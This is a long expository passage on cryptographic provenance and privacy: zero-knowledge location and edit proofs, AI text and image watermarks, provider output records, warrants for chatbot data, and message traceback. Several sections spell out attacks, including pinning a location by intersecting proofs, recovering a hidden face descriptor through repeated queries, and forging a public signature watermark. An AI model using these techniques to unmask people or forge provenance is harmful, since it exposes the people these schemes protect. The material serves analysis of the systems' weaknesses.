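The person who makes the proof chooses the circle, and may choose one that makes her caption look more accurate than it is. A picture taken safely behind the lines could come with a proof that the camera was "within 40 km of" a besieged town, and a reader who saw only a tick beside the town's name would be misled. Verification software should therefore show the circle on a map.

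A small circle, by contrast, can reveal too much. In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a circle with a 10 km radius contains about 1.6 million people, while one with a 50 m radius contains about 40. In countryside with 10 residents per square kilometre, even a 1 km radius includes only about 30. A proof that the photographer stood within 50 m of a particular safe house reveals practically everything the redaction was supposed to hide.

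Wide circles become dangerous in combination. Suppose her true position is (4.9, 0.9) on a map marked in kilometres, and three outlets publish the same picture. Each wants a proof that suits its own story:

- The first proves that she was within 5 km of a border crossing at (0, 0).
- The second proves that she was within 5 km of a power station at (9.8, 0).
- The third proves that she was within 5 km of a cathedral at (4.9, 5.8).

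All three statements are true, since the distances are 4.98, 4.98 and 4.90 km. Each circle covers 78.5 square kilometres, but the first two overlap only in a sliver 200 m wide and 2 km long, or 0.27 square kilometres. The third circle includes only one tip of that sliver, an area of about 7,200 square metres, roughly the size of a football pitch. Anyone who collects the three proofs can go there and check the few buildings in that area.

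Each zero-knowledge proof works as it should and reveals only its own statement, but together the statements narrow her location to a small area. I chose circles that barely overlap to make the effect obvious. Circles around neighbouring landmarks would leave a far larger area.

Awan and Collomosse acknowledge that if a service answered arbitrary questions about a hidden coordinate, an attacker could narrow down the location step by step. Each well-chosen question halves the remaining area, so 22 answers could shrink a 10 km circle to a square about 10 m across. The service can't avoid this by staying silent when the answer is no, because the attacker will take silence as a no.

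The simplest protection is to make one proof per picture and refuse further requests. That requires everyone with the original to cooperate, and the three outlets might not know about each other. Fixed zones would be safer. If every outlet used the same map of districts, they would all prove that the picture came from the same district, and collecting the proofs would reveal nothing extra. *Soft Redaction* covers only distances, but *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs* (2025) describes proofs that a hidden position lies in a zone on a grid. Someone would still have to draw zones with enough people in them.

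### Faces and fingerprints

The same distance test works on longer lists of numbers. A face recognition model turns a face into a descriptor, often 512 numbers, and two pictures of the same person should have descriptors that are close together. Awan and Collomosse imagine a registry where an actor stores her descriptor q with the terms on which others may use her likeness. A company that wants to use an image computes its descriptor v and sends it to the registry, which returns a proof that q and v are within a set distance. The company learns that the image probably shows her, but it doesn't get q. With q, it could recognize her anywhere, and she couldn't change her face the way she could change a leaked password.

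With 512 numbers, a proof took about 6.7 seconds to make and a third of a second to check. Recognition errors are a bigger problem than speed. The best of five models, FaceNet, had a 1.2% error rate at the threshold where the false-match and missed-match rates were equal, and the others ranged from 4.9% to 10.2%. At FaceNet's threshold, comparing an image with all 10,000 people in a registry would return about 120 false matches, each with a valid proof.

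An attacker can recover the hidden descriptor through repeated queries, starting with the descriptor of any public photo of the actor, which the registry will probably match. He raises the first number until the registry can no longer prove a match, then lowers it until the same thing happens. The hidden number is exactly halfway between these two limits. Finding each limit takes about 12 queries, so recovering the full descriptor takes about 12,000, or roughly a day at 6.7 seconds each. Awan and Collomosse consider repeated queries less of a threat here because there are too many possible descriptors to search, but this attack avoids that search by starting from a likely match.

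This attack works because the proof doesn't require v to come from a real picture. The registry could limit the number of queries. It could also compute v itself, but then companies would have to send it their unpublished images.

The fingerprint version addresses cases where someone copies a watermark onto an unrelated picture, so that a lookup returns the wrong manifest. Storing a fingerprint of the original picture in the manifest would expose the mismatch, but a fingerprint that anyone can read also helps forgers design pictures that pass the check and lets outsiders match related records. In soft redaction, the signer or a recovery service keeps the fingerprint secret and proves, for each query, that the picture is close enough to it.

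The results depended heavily on the fingerprint. SSCD, a fingerprint designed for copy detection, rejected all 2,000 pictures with transplanted watermarks, while a general image classifier used as the fingerprint rejected only 418. Proofs took between 2.3 and 6.3 seconds. The test transplanted watermarks onto randomly chosen pictures, so SSCD's perfect score is little evidence that it would stop a forger who designs a picture to pass.

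Face and fingerprint proofs need someone online to answer each query, whereas the location proof travels with the file. If the photographer's recovery service closes, nobody can make new face or fingerprint proofs. The service also sees what people are checking, much as a C2PA registry does.

### Proving how an editor changed the picture

Soft redaction hides part of the record, but the photographer may also need to hide part of the picture, such as a face or a house number. Any crop or blur invalidates the camera's signature. The editing software can sign the new version, but then readers have to trust the software and its key.

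Datta and colleagues replace that trust with a proof. The published picture x, the edit f and the camera's public key are public. The newsroom proves that it knows an original w and a signature σ such that

f(w) = x, and σ is a valid signature on w.

Readers learn that the published image is, for example, a crop of a photo the camera signed, but they learn nothing about what the editor cropped out. The system supports cropping, resizing, blurring and conversion to greyscale. The basic design reveals the camera's key, and therefore the signer, but a proposed variant hides the key too.

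Proving that the signature matches a 90-megabyte original is the hard part. Datta and colleagues therefore have the camera use a different hash, built from simple additions and multiplications. For a 30-megapixel photo, they estimate that a proof takes up to an hour and costs about $2.42 in rented computing. A more powerful signer, such as an AI company's server, can do extra work when it signs, which reduces the time to about five minutes and the cost to about nine cents for most edits. Checking the proof takes about two seconds in a browser.

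Their server had 131 GB of memory, more than most newsrooms have. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, compared newer systems on a laptop with 36 GB, where VerITAS ran out of memory above 4 megapixels. One alternative, *VIMz* (2025), builds its proof in many small steps. TilesProof-MT divides the picture into tiles, an approach from Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, whose *Trust Nobody* (2025) is about making such proofs on a laptop. These are the results for cropping a 33-megapixel photo to half its size:

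| System | Time to make | Memory | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 6.7 minutes | 27 GB | 363 MB | 63 seconds |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 129 KB | 5 minutes |
| VIMz | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9.4 GB | 11 KB | 0.5 seconds |

HyperVerITAS is the fastest for the editor, but its proof is over three times the size of the uncompressed original, which is too large for readers to download just to check a news photo. VIMz looks more suitable for publication because the newsroom makes the proof once, perhaps overnight, and readers can check it in half a second. However, VIMz would be too slow for breaking news. For a newsroom that only wants to crop photos, *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) offers a signature that survives cropping and needs much less computation.

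A proof of an edit can also reveal more than the edited picture does. To convert a pixel to greyscale, VerITAS computes 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue and rounds the result. Because proof systems handle fractions badly, VerITAS gives the verifier the rounding remainders. A pixel with red 120, green 80 and blue 40 comes to 87.6, which rounds to 88. The remainder tells the verifier that the sum was exactly 87.6, whereas the picture alone shows only that it was between 87.5 and 88.5. This rules out about 99% of the colours that would have produced the same grey. Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could use these remainders to reconstruct the original with high fidelity. Their own system keeps the remainders hidden and proves only that they are small. Datta and colleagues had already hidden them for blurring, which is meant to conceal something, but not for greyscale or resizing.

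The main obstacle to using VerITAS or HyperVerITAS with photographs is that cameras would have to adopt the new hash. Neither works on a photo whose camera signed an ordinary SHA-256 hash. A photographer who wants to hide a house number and her location would need more than a proof of the crop, because VerITAS is designed to show that the published photo has the same metadata as the original, including the coordinates. She would have to add soft redaction, with both proofs tied to the same signed original. Otherwise an editor could combine a real photo from one city with a real location from another.

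## Restricting who can detect a watermark, and in which content

A zero-knowledge proof can limit what a reader learns from one photograph. A watermark detector poses a different privacy risk, because anyone who has it can check everything a person has posted for the watermark.

Suppose a town councillor has published 300 long posts under her own name, and a political opponent gets a detector for the AI model she uses. The watermark contains no account number, but he already knows whose posts they are. From the dates and subjects of the watermarked posts, he learns that she started using AI in March and relies on it for housing and tax but never for schools. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) warns that outsiders could use such a profile for phishing, manipulation or attacks on someone's reputation. For example, a fake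 e-mail about her AI subscription would be more convincing if the sender knew which one she had.

Editing protects a single post better than it protects the councillor from profiling. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's text detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages (about 150 words) when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. After a quarter of the words change, it catches only 17%. If the councillor wrote 100 housing posts herself, her opponent would expect the detector to flag one. If AI wrote all 100 and she changed a quarter of the words in each, he would expect it to flag 17. Assuming the errors are independent, the detector would flag five or more posts in only about one in 300 sets of 100 human-written posts. So he couldn't say which posts came from AI, but he could be fairly sure that some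 did.

### Who runs the detector

A provider can keep the detection key secret, share it only with people it trusts, run a service that answers outsiders' queries, or publish everything needed for detection.

| | Secret detection | Provider's query service | Public detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of the text | Key holders can check it themselves; others must hand it over | The provider receives it | It stays on the checker's machine |
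| Profiling | Only key holders can do it | Anyone with access can, but the provider can limit and log queries | Anyone can, without limit or record |
| Forgery | A key holder can usually forge the mark | Repeated queries can guide a forger | Anyone can forge the mark if the same key marks and detects |
| Independent checking | Outsiders without the key can't check | Outsiders get an answer but can't confirm it | Anyone can repeat the test |

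Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, give two reasons not to leave detection to the provider. Someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of her medical record may not want to upload the summary to the provider. And if a court case depends on whether a company's model produced a harmful text, the court shouldn't have to rely on the company's detector.

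Publishing the secret key would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone put the company's mark on human writing, because with most watermarks the same key can be used to detect the mark and to add it. A company falsely blamed for a text could then no longer clear itself by showing that the text lacks its mark, because its accuser could have added one.

### A signature hidden in the text

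Fairoze and colleagues avoid this by hiding a digital signature in the text, so that anyone with the public key can check the mark but only the provider can add it. In one of the tested versions, it works like this:

1. The model writes the first 16 characters as usual.
2. The provider hashes these characters and signs the hash. It adds error correction and scrambles the result with a second hash of the same characters, so the bits look random to anyone without the public key.
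3. The model writes another 16 characters. If their hash gives the next bit of the scrambled signature, the model keeps them, and otherwise it tries again. This continues until the text contains every bit.
4. A checker hashes each block to recover the bits, unscrambles them, and verifies the signature.

With error correction, the signature takes 360 bits, which fill about 5,800 characters. About half of the attempts fail, so the model has to write around 11,500 characters to produce those 5,800. Retrying doesn't help when only one continuation makes sense, such as "Rex", which is almost certainly the next word after "Tyrannosaurus". Error correction therefore lets the model leave up to two wrong bits in the signature.

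Fairoze and colleagues found that checking for the signature took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for a secret-key watermark they also tested. An AI judge's ratings showed no clear difference in quality between marked and unmarked text. But a signature needs more than 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, so most social media posts are too short to contain one. The mark is also fragile because each hash covers all the earlier blocks of the signature. Changing one letter near the start scrambles most of the bits after it. A provider can repeat the signature in a long text, but Fairoze and colleagues concede that the mark is easy to remove.

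The proof that only the provider can mark text doesn't cover forgeries that share a 16-character stretch with genuine marked text, so an attack seems possible. A forger could ask the model for an article that begins "The minister sai" and extract the signature from it. He could then have another model write a different article with the same opening, retrying each block until its hash matches the copied bits. The public key gives him everything he needs, and the new article would pass the check. Requiring a longer opening would make the attack harder, but the same setting controls the length of every block, so the whole text would have to be longer too.

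The design separates detecting a watermark from adding one, so a provider could give the public key to a few newspapers without letting them sign new text as the provider's. This doesn't protect the councillor, though, because every newspaper with the key could scan all her longer posts.

### PP-Mark's two levels of checking

PP-Mark, Ko and Kim's watermark for images, also lets anyone check. It is designed for models that turn a grid of random noise into a picture:

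1. The generator hashes the prompt, the model's name, the image size and the random seed (the number that determines the noise). It combines this hash with its secret key to get a public value, b.
2. From b, it derives 1,000 positions in the noise and a plus or minus sign for each. It shifts the noise up or down at those positions, and the model makes the picture from the result.
3. It records the 1,000 values in a tree of hashes and publishes the top hash.
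4. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that b comes from its secret key and that 32 of the recorded values follow the rule. A hash that depends on the finished picture selects the 32.

If 125 of the 1,000 values are wrong, a random selection of 32 will include at least one of them 98.7% of the time. This assumes that the generator doesn't try many slightly different pictures until it gets a favourable selection.

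A verifier can check a picture at two levels. The first, called Score, runs the image model backwards to estimate the original noise and measures how well it fits the pattern that b predicts. This takes 0.72 seconds. In a test of 100 marked pictures, the lowest score was 17.4, above the threshold of 2.47, which allows 1% false positives. The second level, Accept, also requires the zero-knowledge proof, which works only if no pixel has changed.

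Ko and Kim gave an attacker full access to each detector and tested whether tiny changes to unmarked pictures could make it find a watermark. The attack fooled all six rival detectors every time. It fooled Score on 76% of pictures with one version of Stable Diffusion, an image model, and 11% with a larger version, but it never fooled Accept. Score was better than Accept at finding watermarks after ordinary changes to a picture. With the smaller version, it still found 94% of marks after heavy JPEG compression and 87% after cropping. Pictures that have passed through social media can therefore usually be checked only with Score, the weaker check, which someone with the detector may be able to fool.

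Ko and Kim say that an ordinary signature on a picture's hash is a simpler and equally good way to show that the picture hasn't changed. PP-Mark adds evidence that the company embedded the watermark. In their test, an authorized signer could produce valid signatures for 100 unmarked pictures, but PP-Mark rejected all 100 pictures. That could help an auditor check whether a company marks its output. However, anyone who steals the company's secret key can issue valid proofs in its name.

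Each combination of prompt and seed gives a different b, so b doesn't link a user's pictures to each other. But the public record also contains the hash from step 1, before the secret key is added, and this may let someone confirm a guess at the prompt. Suppose the police find a prompt on a seized laptop and suspect that it produced an anonymous cartoon. They can hash the prompt with every possible seed and compare the results with the cartoon's record. If seeds have 32 bits, there are 4.3 billion to try, and this takes about seven minutes at ten million hashes a second. Adding a secret salt would prevent this, as it can for location hashes.

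Ko and Kim warn that the added traceability could be undesirable "where anonymity or sensitive expression is important". They recommend transparency and safeguards for users but don't specify which. PP-Mark has one accidental safeguard, because neither check works without the public record. If a website strips the record from a picture, nobody can use PP-Mark to profile the person who posted it, but nobody can verify the picture either.

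### Keys that work on only some subjects

Huang and colleagues instead limit which texts each key can test. In their example, a conference wants its area chairs, who each oversee the submissions on one subject, to check for AI-written papers. If authors had a detector, they could edit a paper until the watermark disappeared. A chair with an unrestricted key could test papers outside their area.

In attribute-based watermarking, every text has one or more labels, or attributes, such as "economics" or "medicine". The provider can issue a key that detects marks only in texts labelled "economics". The obvious method, creating a separate key for every combination of labels, would require 2⁵⁰ keys, or about a million billion, for just 50 possible labels.

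A constrained pseudorandom function makes this unnecessary. It converts each combination of labels into a number that looks random. With a master key, the provider can compute the number for any combination. The provider derives constrained keys from the master key, and each works only for combinations that satisfy a rule, such as "includes economics". All other numbers look random to the holder of a constrained key.

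When an author asks the model for a paper, the system does the following:

1. The model writes a draft, and a classifier labels it.
2. The master key converts the labels into a number, which the system uses to create the key for a pseudorandom code. This code produces strings of bits that look like coin tosses, but someone with the code's key can recognize them even after some bits have changed.
3. The model writes the paper again, using one of these strings for its random word choices, and the author receives this version.

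When the economics chair checks a submission, her software labels it, computes the same number, estimates the random bits from the word choices, and tests whether those bits belong to the code. If the paper is about medicine, she can't compute the number with her key. Huang and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, she can't distinguish a marked medicine paper from an unmarked one. Her key also doesn't help her remove the mark from that paper with small edits. A paper about the economics of medicine has both labels, so either chair can test it.

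In the prototype, each key found most of the marks in its own subject, but it also raised many alarms in others:

| Key | Texts flagged in its own subject | Texts flagged in the other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 86% | 22–33% |
| Economics | 88% | 14–28% |
| Art | 88% | 22–29% |
| Software | 98% | 16–24% |
| Sports | 88% | 22–26% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the rates in the last column to the code's false alarms, which also occur on random, unrelated bits, rather than to a leak. The chair therefore learns little from an alarm outside her subject. Inside her subject, the same false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose AI wrote ten of 100 economics submissions, and the key wrongly flags 23% of the human-written ones, the average rate for other subjects in the table. She would catch about nine of the ten AI papers but wrongly flag about 21 human authors, so more than two-thirds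 of her accusations would be false.

The results come from a small language model and one prompt per subject. Generating a 400-token text took 10.5 seconds with the mark and 5.6 without it, and each check took 4.6 seconds. Huang and colleagues say that inserting or deleting words easily disrupts detection. An author might also escape detection by changing the paper enough that the classifier labels it differently, since the security proof assumes that small edits don't change the labels.

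Giving the chair her own key creates a practical problem, because the prototype has to run the text through the language model again to recover the random bits. If the model is proprietary, she would have to send the submission to the provider, which could then enforce her permissions with an ordinary login instead of a constrained key. If the model is public, she can run the check herself, but authors can run the same model without a watermark. A recovery method that doesn't need the model would solve this, and the framework allows designers to substitute one.

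Even if the prototype made no errors, restricting a key by subject would be a poor way to restrict what it is used for. The classifier reads only the text, so it can recognize an economics paper but can't tell whether someone submitted it to this conference. The economics chair could therefore use her key on a rival's blog or on the councillor's tax posts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't stop a chair from misusing her key within its scope. A key for medicine would be especially intrusive, because its holder could search public posts for people who use AI to write about their illnesses.

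The provider can still test everything with its master key. The security proof covers only an attacker with one constrained key, but a conference would issue several. If two chairs shared their keys, they could test papers in both areas, but the proof doesn't establish whether they could also learn anything about papers in a third.

### Who can use today's detectors

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let anyone check images or other files for their marks, but all three restrict access to their text detectors.

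| Provider | What anyone can check | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported files, for Content Credentials | Approved public-interest organizations and some business customers |
| Google | Images, audio and video | Early testers and people admitted from a waitlist |
| OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs | Approved research, academic and similar institutions |

Claude's text detector is in private preview. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, news outlets and fact-checkers, regulators and the police, schools and universities, independent researchers, and civil society groups in the EU are among those who can apply. Some companies can also get access to check the marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to expand access. It restricts who can use the detector but describes no technical limit on which texts they can test. A newspaper with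 access could check a leaked memo or every post the councillor has written.

OpenAI is stricter. A newspaper can use its public tools for images, audio and PDFs, but OpenAI limits text detection to institutions that study how well it works or how people understand the results. Business customers who turn on text watermarking don't get the detector either. In 2024 The Decoder reported that OpenAI had a highly accurate detector for ChatGPT text but wasn't releasing it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, says that text detection still has significant limitations and that views about its responsible use are still developing.

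The detector's accuracy also depends on the language. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI detected the watermark in 69.0% of Spanish texts but only 42.2% of Romanian ones, though it can strengthen the watermark in languages where detection is weak. Without that adjustment, a university that used the detector on everyone would catch a larger share of the students who submitted watermarked text in Spanish than of those who did so in Romanian.

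Outside researchers can test a detector even when access to it is restricted. OpenAI is working with researchers at Cornell, ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, who can study its detector's errors. It also plans to release its watermarking code. Google's *SynthID Detector* says that Google has already released the code for SynthID's text watermark. Outsiders can use such code to study the method, but they need the provider's secret key to find the watermark in its output.

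Google's SynthID Detector, a web portal, accepts text as well as images, audio and video, according to Engadget's *SynthID Detector can check media to see if it was generated* (2025). Journalists, media professionals and researchers can join the waitlist, and everyone else can check images, audio and video in the Gemini app. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) describes another service that Google is testing with partners such as Snap, Canva and Shutterstock. This service looks for noise patterns and other traces in the pixels, and can recognize images from other companies' popular models as well as Google's. People who want to keep their use of AI private therefore can't rely on choosing a tool without a watermark.

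Google and OpenAI say that these image-checking services don't keep the pictures people submit. That protects the person who checks a picture but not the one who posted it. OpenAI limits how many checks each user of its public service can make, which makes it harder to scan a whole website. But a hostile client could still upload an illustrator's portfolio of forty pictures one at a time in an afternoon.

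## Provider records and identification under set conditions

A provider that puts no account number in its watermark may still be able to find out who generated a text or picture. If it keeps copies of what its model produces, it can search them for a match and look up the account that requested it. This method doesn't rely on a mark in the file, so the user can't prevent it by removing one.

### Searching past outputs

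Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a program called DIPPER that rewrites AI text so that detectors miss it. They then proposed a defence, which works as follows:

1. The provider stores every text its model produces, in a form that makes similar texts easy to find.
2. Someone submits a text of unknown origin.
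3. The provider finds the stored text most similar to it and computes a similarity score. An exact copy scores 1.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the provider reports that its model produced the text.

The published method returns only yes or no. But if the provider stores an account number with each text, it can also see who requested the closest match.

Krishna and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would match by mistake. In a database of 3,000 answers from a small model, the search found 97.8% of them after DIPPER's heaviest rewriting, whereas a watermark detector found 55.8%. With 15 million stored texts, the search found 97.3% of rewritten book-like passages and 80.4% of Wikipedia-like ones. When texts were only 20 tokens long, it found fewer than a quarter. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a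 test in which five rounds of rewriting cut accuracy by 75%, though some of those texts may have lost their original meaning.

A 1% error rate is a serious problem when matches identify accounts. If a university submitted 5,000 essays that students had written themselves, about 50 would match something in the database. Each match would point to a real customer, who probably had nothing to do with the essay. Famous texts cause false matches too, since a customer who asks for the Gettysburg Address adds it to the database under her account. Searching only records from the weeks before a text appeared would reduce chance matches.

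Storing provider records costs little. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all of ChatGPT's answers would take up five terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. An image provider can store a fingerprint of each picture instead of the picture itself. At two kilobytes each, fingerprints for a billion pictures take up two terabytes. If the provider also stored an account number with each fingerprint, it could trace a picture to an account even after the customer had deleted the picture.

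People disagree about whether providers should keep such records against a customer's wishes. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to temporarily override deletion requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Overriding these requests could affect many people who have no abuse to hide. OpenAI fully or partly completed about 739,000 deletion requests in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026).

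Providers say little about what they search. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* says the internal image and audio search tools mentioned earlier are meant to assess whether OpenAI's products made a clip. It doesn't say whether the tools also identify the account used to make it. Google's SynthID team has suggested comparing pictures with stored fingerprints, but mainly to catch forged watermarks.

Even a yes-or-no search service can leak private information. Someone who suspects that a colleague asked a chatbot about an illness could submit likely answers and see which match. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of queries and admitting only trusted users, such as teachers. People may also seek the stored conversations for reasons unrelated to tracing abuse. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objects to the newspaper's demand for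 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a lawsuit between them.

### Two warrants

In October 2025 the Forbes journalist Thomas Brewster reported on the first known US federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data (*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*). Agents from Homeland Security Investigations wanted to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and shared some prompts and answers. According to heise's *Precedent*, one prompt was a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, and another produced verses in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

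The agents had no account name, so their warrant identified the account by its owner's prompts and ChatGPT's replies. They asked for his other conversations, his name and address, and his payment data. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public.

However, the agents didn't need it to identify him. According to heise, the suspect had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, his father had served in Afghanistan, and he was having medical examinations. These details led them to a man who had worked at Ramstein Air Force Base. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in the District of Maine.

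The second case involves sexual deepfakes. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports on a man accused of a long harassment campaign against a couple. He exercised with the wife and, according to an FBI affidavit, secretly filmed her. The FBI obtained a warrant for his conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The FBI also says he used Grok to write a complaint to her husband's employer.

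Here the records did connect the videos to the person who allegedly made them, but investigators already knew whose account they wanted. Neither case shows police learning a name from a provider's records. Such cases may well exist without being public, because courts often keep warrants sealed.

Demands for OpenAI's data have risen quickly, as a comparison of OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* with OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows:

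| Type of government request | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as account details | 57 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and outputs | 13 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 28 |

The total grew about elevenfold, from 71 to 794. That is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the figures don't show how many requests began with a prompt or a picture instead of a known account.

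In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) thinks the Maine warrant was properly narrow. It described one user, with plenty of evidence against him, and ChatGPT's long, specific answers made it very unlikely that another account would match. She worries about later "reverse prompt warrants", which police could use to identify everyone who entered a particular prompt. Police have already demanded lists of people who searched Google for a particular address. Such a list might include an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

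OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, and enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A broad reverse prompt warrant would not meet the second requirement, but that requirement is OpenAI's own and a court might not accept it. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list many.

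She compares this to geofence warrants, which ask a company for every phone that was near a place at a certain time. After Google began complying, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer geofence warrants.

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they get someone's phone location history from a company. But it left a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant in that case was reasonable, as Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains. So the ruling doesn't settle whether police may demand a list of everyone who typed a particular prompt.

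### What victims need from the records

A pupil who finds a fake nude picture of herself at school has good reason to want providers to keep records. She has the picture but no account name, and the only people who know who made it may be classmates who won't talk. If a provider can match the picture to a stored output, the police have a lead. The log may also show whether the same person made pictures of other girls, which the police could not learn from a watermark.

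She can't ask OpenAI for the name, because its data request policy covers government agencies and excludes private litigants. She would have to go through the police or sue. OpenAI preserves a user's data for 90 days if an agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. It warns that without such a request, the records may be lost. The police may find it hard to write one before anyone knows which account to preserve.

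Because she is a child, there is another route that doesn't need a legal demand. When OpenAI finds child sexual abuse material on its platforms, it reports the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organization that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* says these reports may include information about the user responsible. OpenAI filed 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, although several can concern the same user or picture. Many of the leads that providers give the police probably come this way, and the figures for government requests don't include them. This route isn't open to adult victims of sexual deepfakes.

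Account details may be useless to someone cheated by a romance-scam chatbot, because the scammer can sign up with a stolen card. But the provider could still use its records to warn the other people the bot was talking to.

Some victims already know who is responsible. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended, after his former girlfriend sued the company (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI needs records connecting accounts to people both to find a particular man's account, as she required, and to identify the person behind an account, as the pupil requires.

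### When nobody kept a record

If the pupil's classmate made the picture with a model on his own computer, no provider has the prompt, the output or an account. Watermarks don't solve this, because people who run open models themselves can leave them out, as Krishna and colleagues note. A search also covers only one provider's outputs, so the police might have to ask ten companies and still learn nothing.

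*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of methods for checking AI-generated pictures and video, concludes that detectors can estimate whether a file is synthetic but usually can't identify who made it.

This limit makes logging every output less attractive, because the most careful offenders can avoid it while everyone else's prompts stay on a server. But many offenders aren't careful. Both men in the warrant cases allegedly used commercial chatbots, and one described his prompts to an undercover agent. Records from commercial services can help catch people like them, though not someone who runs his own model.

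When there is no generation record, investigators can try to trace how the picture spread.

### Tracing a reported message

In an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, only the sender and the recipients can read a message, so the company that runs the app can't see who first sent the pupil's picture. Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019), in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, designed a way to find out after someone reports it. In simplified form, it works like this:

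1. When Max sends the picture to Ben, Max's app creates a random key and sends it with the picture. The company stores a record of the message that is unreadable without that key.
2. When Ben forwards the picture to Clara, his app creates a new key for her. It encrypts the old key under the new one and adds the result to the company's record of this message.
3. If Clara reports the picture, her app gives the company the picture and her key. This opens the record of Ben's message, which contains the key to the record of Max's.
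4. The record of Max's message has no earlier key, so the company knows that the chain starts with him.

Tyagi and colleagues call this path traceback. They also describe tree traceback, which reveals everyone who received the picture through forwarding. *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* (Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh, 2021) proposed an alternative that reveals only the source, so a report would identify Max without exposing Ben.

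Source tracking works whether a picture came from a commercial service, a private computer or a camera, but it finds only the first sender in a chain of forwards. If Max had saved the picture from a website, or photographed it on another boy's screen, source tracking would still identify only him, and someone would have to ask him where he got it.

Both designs also let a single recipient trigger the tracing. Bell and Eskandarian (2024) point out that one person who dislikes a legitimate message can therefore expose its author. If the cartoonist's drawing of a minister reached a member of the minister's staff, that person could report it and expose the cartoonist.

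Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging*, address this by revealing the source only after many people have complained. This protects the cartoonist from one hostile official, though perhaps not from a government that can organize a thousand complaints. It also works badly for the pupil, because a picture that circulates among 30 classmates will never get 1,000 complaints, however much harm it does. Lowering the threshold enough to help her would also let a small group use it against anyone.

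India's government wanted to trace messages without waiting for users to report them. According to *Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of moderation in encrypted apps, the government suggested that companies either attach the originator's encrypted identity to each message or keep a database of hashes of everything people send. With the database, an official who has the cartoon could ask who sent it first, even if no recipient objected to it. A provider that stores a searchable fingerprint of every AI output has much the same power over its own users.

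*Thinking about traceability* (2021), a post about the Indian rules on the blog Cryptography Engineering, expresses doubt that tracing would catch any criminal who takes steps to hide. Later designs have improved privacy. In *How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2025), Branco, Green and colleagues aim to trace only content that has spread widely. They say that earlier systems either don't protect users from a dishonest company or trace only content that someone has banned in advance.

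### A signature that several parties must open

Group signatures, which stay anonymous until someone with a special key opens them, would let the news agency find out which of its photographers signed a fake. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) credits the idea to the cryptographers Chaum and van Heyst. One common construction has five steps:

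1. The agency gives each photographer a credential that contains a secret member number. A separate party, the opener, publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key.
2. To sign a picture, the photographer's software encrypts her member number with the opener's public key. It uses fresh random numbers each time, so no two of her signatures look alike.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that she has a valid credential and that the encrypted number is the one in it. The proof also covers the picture's hash, as with BBS signatures.
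4. A reader checks the proof and learns that some member of the agency signed the picture.
5. If the picture turns out to be fake, the opener decrypts the number. The opener also produces a proof that the decryption is correct, so it can't falsely blame somebody else.

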